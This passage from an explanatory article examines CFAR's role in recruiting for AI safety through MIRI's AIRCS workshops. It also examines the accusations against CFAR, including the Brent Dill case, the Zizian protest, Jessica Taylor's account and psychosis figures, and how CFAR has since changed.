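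The lawyer had warned of almost exactly this in 2016. It could happen without anyone being dishonest. Salamon was trying to build a tool for better reasoning, but she kept it in the programme partly because people agreed with her after using it. She still recommends Focusing, but says in the discussion under *What's going on at CFAR?* that she doesn't like internal double crux.

### Making AIRCS look impressive

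MIRI kept much of its research secret during the AIRCS years, which made recruiting for MIRI hard because the staff could not show guests the work and ask what they thought of it. Salamon decided that guests should at least be able to see how well people at MIRI and CFAR could think, and judge the research from that.

She described this to herself as showing people true evidence, but in *Comment reply* she admits that she had started from the wish to make them trust her and the organisations she worked with. It affected how she behaved:

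- She avoided asking basic questions about neural networks, the technology behind modern AI, because they would have shown how little she knew.
- She gave opinions on AI safety when she could defend them, often with her best guess at what Yudkowsky thought. She often kept quiet about her own ideas if they might look stupid, or if they went against MIRI's position and seemed likely to be wrong.
- She chose some of the classes, and arranged parts of the workshop, so that guests would think the staff were clever and competent.

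Most recruiters do things like this, as Salamon points out, and people don't expect them to volunteer what their staff don't understand. But AIRCS was also supposed to help people reason about a difficult question, so guests needed to hear where the staff were unsure. Hiding ignorance to look clever also works less well once people know about it. The practice fell short of the standard Salamon had set in December 2016.

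The guests were also being asked to take a large risk with very little information. In December 2020 MIRI announced that its main secret line of research had largely failed. This shows that a guest could be right to admire the people at MIRI and still have no idea whether the project was worth joining. It doesn't prove that the workshops gave a false impression of the researchers' ability, because good researchers often fail.

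### How much difference did it make?

Salamon says that some guests moved to the Bay Area to work at MIRI and others helped to found FLI. CFAR's defenders emphasized FLI in the 2016 debate. The physicist Max Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn had both attended CFAR workshops before helping to set up FLI with other alumni. In January 2015, FLI held a conference in Puerto Rico that brought Elon Musk together with leading AI researchers, and Musk pledged $10 million for AI safety research. A commenter on *Further discussion of CFAR's focus on AI safety* said FLI could do this only because its leaders had attended CFAR and it had many volunteers inspired by CFAR.

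If that is right, it may be the most important thing CFAR did for AI safety. But it depends on a long series of events, some of which would probably have happened without CFAR. Tallinn didn't need a workshop to worry about AI. He co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge in 2012, the year CFAR opened. The volunteers are better evidence of CFAR's influence, since it is harder to see how else a new organisation would have found so many so quickly.

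The same difficulty affects any list of successful alumni. CFAR preferred guests who seemed likely to work on AI safety, so many of them would have entered the field without the workshops. Suppose 20 out of 100 guests were going to enter the field anyway, and the workshop persuaded five more. CFAR could then truthfully say that 25 of its alumni worked in AI safety, but it would have caused only a fifth of those careers.

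CFAR's 2017 impact report tried to account for this, but the 18% of participants it counted as successes include people in any career that CFAR considered high-impact, so the share for AI safety alone could be no higher than that. A proper comparison would need similar applicants whom CFAR had turned away at random, and the 2012 trial was far too small to detect an effect on careers.

Finding the right people may have been most of what CFAR achieved, according to a commenter on *Comment reply*, who adds that there may not have been many such people to find and that the training might take ten years to show results. This would weaken the claim that CFAR's classes turned ordinary guests into AI researchers, but CFAR could still have helped the field by putting suitable people in a house together for four days. Many guests told Salamon that they had made friends at a workshop for the first time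 since college, ten or more years earlier. Someone who is half-persuaded about AI and lives far from anyone who shares the worry may well need friends more than another argument.

The lawyer was not impressed. In 2011, he or she had hoped that CFAR would produce rationalist tycoons, mayors and Olympic athletes, whose success would attract more people to the project. Five years later, he or she saw some reasonably happy families, an annual holiday party and a couple of research institutes whose success nobody could measure. Another reader thought this unfair to FLI, to the companies that people in the community had started, and to effective altruism, which had also gained from CFAR. Salamon guesses that CFAR helped effective altruists to keep caring about what was true as many newcomers joined, but she says she isn't sure that its influence was good.

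CFAR probably brought some people into AI safety who would otherwise have done something else, and brought others in sooner. The best evidence is for the introductions CFAR made, because people remember whom they met and what they did next. There is much less evidence that the classes made anyone a better safety researcher, apart from a few cases like Kmett's.

### After the recruiting stopped

CFAR no longer plans its work around AI. In *What's going on at CFAR?*, Salamon says CFAR doesn't aim to recruit people to AI safety, to persuade them to support better AI policies, or to bring about any particular future for AI. She adds that her own motives "do and don't relate to AI safety; it's complicated".

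She began to have doubts about recruiting in about 2020. In a footnote to *CFAR update, and New CFAR workshops*, she compares some of her efforts for CFAR and MIRI to the way the Democratic Party tries to get large numbers of people to conform in their beliefs. She had come to think that this approach was useless in predictable ways, and that fear and urgency had made things worse.

The new CFAR therefore doesn't ask staff or guests to make sacrifices on the grounds that these might somehow help with AI. They are supposed to try things for themselves and continue only if they can see some benefit in the near or medium term. Salamon says the change has already made the workshops more pleasant to run. After the November 2025 pilot, another instructor, Jack Carroll, told her that for the first time they had liked the participants instead of feeling at war with them.

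AI is still part of her thinking. She believes the rationalist community tends to help AI companies, and she would like the workshops to make people more willing to ask whether their work is doing any good. But she describes this as "only a hope", and CFAR has no programme for it.

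## What harm has CFAR been accused of, and how has it answered?

CFAR has admitted the most fault in the case of Brent Dill, a member of the Berkeley rationalist community who attended its workshops and helped at its events. In September 2018, three posts on Medium accused him of abusing partners. CFAR later said it found the allegations credible. It had received a complaint about him eight months before the posts and had decided not to ban him.

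### The Brent Dill case

One of Dill's former partners had taken the complaint to the Alumni Community Disputes Council (ACDC) in January 2018. CFAR had set up this panel the year before to hear disputes and recommend what to do. It had three unpaid members, one of whom worked for CFAR. According to CFAR's first statement after the Medium posts, the panel was answering the narrow question of whether CFAR should ban Dill from its community space, given the information available. In April the panel recommended against a ban, and CFAR's leaders, Salamon and Telleen-Lawton, accepted this.

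They did so without knowing that anyone had alleged abuse, because ACDC had left the allegations out of its report to protect people's privacy. In a longer 2019 account, CFAR says they should still have seen that something was wrong. ACDC's report repeated Dill's stories about himself almost word for word and read like "a pro-Brent press release".

When the Medium posts came out, ACDC emailed a number of people in the community and named the accuser. It also presented its recommendation as something closer to a verdict on Dill, and wrongly claimed that the posts contained nothing new. Most of the first post matched the complaint, but the other two did not. Two days later CFAR provisionally banned Dill, disbanded the panel and apologised.

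The 2019 account also says that many of CFAR's staff found Dill manipulative. They had kept him out of some events, but without a consistent policy. He told several of them that he wanted to take "control of CFAR", which they mostly took as an unwanted offer of help. Nobody looked up his old writing online, where they might have learned that other communities had thrown him out.

CFAR nevertheless let Dill help at the 2017 session of ESPR, its European summer camp for high-school students. There he invited a student who was a minor to leave early and join him at Burning Man. He had persuaded a staff member to ask the camp director for permission. Other staff stepped in to stop it, and by then the student had decided not to go. CFAR says the student does not feel harmed. It kept Dill away from youth programmes afterwards but not from everything else, and he came to two workshop afterparties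 after the complaint had reached ACDC.

CFAR blames itself for putting a lot of work into its classes and very little into vetting guests and volunteers. It also blames itself for relying on its staff's judgment of a man who was working hard to influence that judgment, when it needed procedures that would work even if he succeeded. For instance, the ACDC panel had no rule about when to contact more of an accused person's former partners, and CFAR had not made sure that the panel studied how other organisations investigate abuse. CFAR promised to be more cautious about invitations and made it easier for staff to veto a guest or report a concern.

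CFAR knew of no serious harm that resulted directly from Dill's involvement with it. But many people said they had met him at CFAR events, or had trusted him more because they saw him there.

The account is frank, and some of the most damaging details are public only because CFAR published them, but it took a while to appear. One critic, who had privately pressed the leaders for a fuller version, complained that CFAR had been coy in its early statements about Dill's ties to current staff and about the summer camp, and had at first left the affair out of its 2019 progress report. A staff member who worked on the inquiry said that Salamon and the other person running it had spent hundreds of hours trying to understand what had happened and to avoid protecting CFAR's reputation.

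### The Westminster Woods protest

On 15 November 2019 police arrested four people in robes and Guy Fawkes masks at Westminster Woods, a retreat in Sonoma County, California, where CFAR was holding an event. They had allegedly barricaded the site. In their flyers they accused MIRI of paying off a blackmailer with donors' money to cover up accusations of sexual misconduct. They also said that CFAR's leader discriminated against trans women, and that CFAR had developed hardly any new mental techniques. Salamon herself made a similar criticism of CFAR's lack of progress three years later. The other two accusations are much more serious, and the flyers are not evidence that they are true.

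People also disagreed about who had called the police. Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, first heard that someone close to CFAR had told the police the protesters had a gun, which they didn't. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021), she corrects this, writing that the camp's administrators made the call that brought a SWAT team, though a CFAR executive had previously called the police about the same group.

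The protesters belonged to a circle around a writer known as Ziz, which had broken away from the community around CFAR because it considered that community corrupt. Others later called its members the Zizians. By January 2025, people associated with the group were suspects or persons of interest in an attempted murder in 2022 and in four killings in 2023 and 2025, including that of a US Border Patrol officer. Two people linked to the group also died in these incidents.

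All of this violence came years after the group had turned against CFAR, so it is weak evidence of how the workshops affect an ordinary participant. It is more relevant to a worry Salamon has had since, that people who get used to following instructions about their own minds may later follow someone worse.

### Jessica Taylor's account

Taylor worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017 and knew CFAR through its staff and events. She wrote her post after a former member of Leverage Research, a self-improvement group that had recruited some CFAR alumni, described her bad experiences there. Taylor claimed that most of what had gone wrong at Leverage had also happened around MIRI and CFAR between 2017 and 2019.

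Much of the post is about secrecy. As MIRI's leaders came to expect human-level AI sooner, they told researchers not to ask one another what they were working on. Taylor says people discouraged her from publishing a blog post on when such AI might arrive, because discussing this openly could make it arrive sooner. She also became afraid to criticise the organisations. At one point she imagined a MIRI executive having her killed, though she says she would have bet heavily against it happening.

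In October 2017 she had a psychotic breakdown and spent one to two weeks in a psychiatric hospital. She had taken psychedelic drugs as part of an attempt to fix several problems in her mind at once. While ill, she believed she could destroy the world with small movements of thought. She asks whether this is surprising after more than a year among people who urged her to take seriously the idea that a blog post could destroy the world. She knew of at least three other people in her social circle who had been in psychiatric hospitals.

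Taylor's main complaint about CFAR itself concerns "debugging", in which one person helps another find and fix unhelpful mental habits. She says that people with more power usually debugged those with less, and that Salamon did a lot of it. She had also heard that CFAR sometimes mixed these sessions with arguments about who should stay in the organisation. If so, an employee could hardly tell whether a colleague was trying to help them or to win the argument.

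Nate Soares, who ran MIRI at the time, replied that he thought Taylor was truthfully reporting what she remembered, but he corrected some points, such as her description of MIRI's plans for saving the world. Salamon was relieved that somebody had raised the subject and did not read the post as saying that CFAR was unusually bad. Another commenter first wrote that Leverage had been ten times worse, then changed this to "substantially worse".

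Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and well-known blogger in the community, offered a different explanation. He wrote that Taylor had belonged to a group around Michael Vassar, a former head of MIRI, and alleged that this group made people paranoid about MIRI and CFAR and encouraged them to take a lot of drugs. He thought most, and maybe all, of the people who became psychotic had been involved with Vassar's group or with the Zizians. He admitted he didn't have hard evidence for every part of this.

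Readers found him persuasive. *Occupational Infohazards* (2021), a follow-up Taylor wrote partly to answer him, records that her post had more than 200 points on LessWrong before his comment and 61 some weeks later, while the comment had 382. The points reflect readers' opinions of the two accounts, and few readers could have known which was right.

An anonymous commenter then claimed that at least four people who had worked with CFAR or MIRI in some capacity, and had not listened to Vassar, also had psychotic episodes. A CFAR staff member did not know who these people could be and called several of the commenter's other claims flatly false. A former manager of the mainline workshops found the comment partly surprising and partly believable. He pointed out that CFAR used five or ten volunteers at a time, month after month, so "worked in some capacity" might cover hundreds of people.

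The secrecy is the best-supported part of Taylor's account, since MIRI openly kept much of its research private. The cause of the breakdowns is much harder to establish. Secrecy, fear, drugs, lost sleep and Vassar's ideas could all have contributed to one person's breakdown, and nobody has compared the number of cases with the number expected in a similar group of young people. Taylor herself says that the link to the organisations is hard to determine when many of those affected worked for neither.

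### Sabien's warning

When CFAR announced its return in 2025, Duncan Sabien wrote in a comment on *CFAR update, and New CFAR workshops* that he would not want anyone he loved to attend. He knew much of the new staff from his own years at CFAR. He said he had seen certain staff members put their own agendas, often undisclosed and not always about AI, ahead of what was good for participants. He estimated that more than 95% of participants had no problem, and said the others were people whom someone on the staff thought they could use.

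Salamon rejected this. She said she had always felt a duty of care, and that she generally told people when she had an agenda for them, such as recruiting them to AI safety. Another commenter replied that people who disclose a conflict of interest are usually no less biased than those who don't.

Someone who had worked at AIRCS, the workshops that recruited for MIRI, mostly supported her. Circling took up about a quarter of the timetable, so staff would spend days in intimate conversation with guests and then quickly decide in a meeting who was not good enough, which could feel callous. But the website said openly that the workshops were for recruitment, and this person knew of no case in which staff had exploited anyone or treated them badly.

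Sabien gave no names or incidents. A reader objected that this left CFAR under suspicion with no way to respond, since nobody can rebut or fix an unspecified complaint. Sabien replied that he was being as specific as he could under constraints he wished he didn't have. He also noted that the votes on his warning were almost evenly split, as one would expect if CFAR reliably harmed a few people and left the rest unharmed. Such a split could also mean that people simply disagreed about whether to trust him.

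The only evidence left is the word of two people who worked together for years. Sabien was well placed to see what he describes, and he loses friends by giving a warning like this. But he gives no specific cases, and even one or two would make his accusation far more useful to somebody deciding whether to go.

Salamon did concede a good deal. She thinks CFAR damaged people's ability to reason in groups by encouraging them to line up behind a shared story. Another commenter, who had found CFAR very helpful, similarly complained that it had not treated newcomers as having a say in that story. Salamon also suspects that a number of guests suffered "subtle damage" to their skills and outlook that neither they nor CFAR could easily trace. She says she has harmed people by trying to talk to parts of their minds that could not cope with outside pressure. Few of these people were mainline guests,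 and many felt that their lives would not matter unless they kept working at CFAR, MIRI or somewhere similar.

The staff had a hard time too. In *What's going on at CFAR?*, Salamon compares them to a touring band, always exhausted and always having to put on the next show. Staff members also sometimes used rather invasive psychological techniques to get a colleague to push harder for a project they themselves cared about.

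### The figures on psychosis and mania

In the same 2025 discussion, a commenter asked why people in the community were not more alarmed that a rationality workshop could set off psychosis, a state in which people can't tell what is real. Salamon replied that among about 1,800 people who had attended events of four and a half days or more, she knew of two who had a full-blown manic or psychotic episode during or soon after a workshop. For comparison, she knew of one among the people who had been accepted and had agreed to come but had not yet attended.

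Two in 1,800 is about one in 900, which sounds reassuring. There are several reasons not to lean on it:

- Two cases are very few. If CFAR ran the same programme again with the same risks, it could easily see none, or five.
- Salamon does not say how many people were in the comparison group, or how long they typically waited. One case among 200 people would mean something quite different from one among 2,000.
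- She counts only the cases she heard about. Somebody who fell ill a month later and blamed the workshop might not have told CFAR.
- The figures are for guests. Taylor's worry was mostly about people who lived and worked in the community for years.

Both guests had previously had a milder episode, or something like one. The first had his after reading the Sequences, a couple of years before he came. In about 2018, the second tried cannabis from another participant during the class on comfort zones, without the staff's knowledge, and this seemed to set off the episode. Salamon says that meditation retreats and other intensive courses have the same problem with people who are prone to such episodes. That may well be true, and it is a good reason to screen guests at all of them.

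### Is "cult" the right word?

People already worried that MIRI was a cult when Taylor joined in 2015. She and others see resemblances to a cult mostly in the community that CFAR shared with MIRI. They describe a small group whose members believed that the future of the world depended on it, spent nearly all their time together and drifted away from family and old friends. Taylor also remembers Salamon objecting that Vassar was causing someone at MIRI to "downvote Eliezer in his head", because the community would then no longer agree on who its leaders were. Salamon has since said she was worried about hearing only the reasons to think less of Yudkowsky.

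Outside reporters have noticed some of the same problems. Jennifer Kahn, who attended a workshop for her 2016 profile, found the techniques useful but disliked the groupthink, the jargon and the lack of privacy. A Bloomberg article, reposted in 2023 as *Abuse in LessWrong and rationalist communities in Bloomberg*, says that when a woman asked about stories of sexual misconduct by male leaders in the rationalist scene, her peers treated them as small flaws next to the threat of an AI apocalypse. The passage is about the wider scene rather than CFAR, but anyone at CFAR who believed the same thing about AI could have used the same excuse.

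CFAR lacks other usual features of a cult. Participants go home after four and a half days and can ask for their money back. The handbook is free online. Former staff criticise CFAR publicly under their own names, and its leader publishes long lists of her own mistakes. Taylor doesn't think "cult" is the most useful complaint, because ordinary companies can also do serious psychological damage. She doesn't regret choosing MIRI over Google.

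In *Comment reply*, Salamon agrees with a reader that self-help groups tend to become "dangerously culty dangerously quickly". She suggests that this happens when a group starts to believe that certain people can fix your psychological bugs, and that anything in you that gets in the way of the cause is probably a bug. People with power over your job or your friendships then also have a reason to work on your mind, and if you object, they may count the objection as another bug. Mistakes are hard to undo because you have to notice them with the mind that was changed.

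She also says that much of mainstream life is a cult in the same sense, and gives academia as an example because it is good at keeping people in academia. Used that broadly, the word isn't much use, because it doesn't distinguish a university department from a group that people are afraid to leave. But her description of the mechanism is better than the label. It fits what Taylor says about debugging, and it applies far more to staff and close associates than to someone who came for one long weekend.

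### What CFAR has changed

CFAR now advises people with a history of mania, hypomania (a milder form of mania) or psychosis not to attend its workshops, or at least to talk to their psychiatrist first. It asks everyone to leave cannabis and other recreational drugs at home. These are sensible responses to the two known cases, though they depend on participants knowing their own history and acting on the warning.

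Instructors now work part-time, which should make it easier for them to disagree, leave or admit that a workshop is doing harm. They are also supposed to claim less authority. Some guests used to arrive expecting experts to tell them what to do. In *What's going on at CFAR?*, Salamon worries that people who practise this kind of deference may be easier for a real cult leader to exploit. "I speak from experience," she adds. After the November 2025 pilot, she thought the deference problem looked solved because guests were friendlier, exit surveys were more positive and instructors were more relaxed. One workshop is weak evidence, and guests who defer too much to their teachers may also give them good reviews.

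CFAR now promises less about vetting than it did after the Dill case, when it said it would err on the side of caution. Salamon says CFAR will try not to admit people whose character seems unusually bad, but that she is not very good at judging character and does not intend to avoid every risk. She warns guests not to assume that CFAR has checked the other alumni. For example, she would not want Vassar at an introductory workshop but might invite him to a reunion.

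She has been similarly open about the possible return of Michael "Valentine" Smith, whom CFAR excluded from staff and volunteer roles in 2018 but still welcomed as an alumnus. She does not explain in her post why CFAR excluded him. She writes that because CFAR had announced the exclusion publicly, she should be just as public about changing her mind, and that a fundraising appeal was a good place to do so because anyone who objected could refuse to donate. She had worked closely with Smith for two years at LARC/Bramble and found it "comfortable, wholesome, and generative". The only reservation she states is that he has rather more charisma than CFAR now wants in an instructor.
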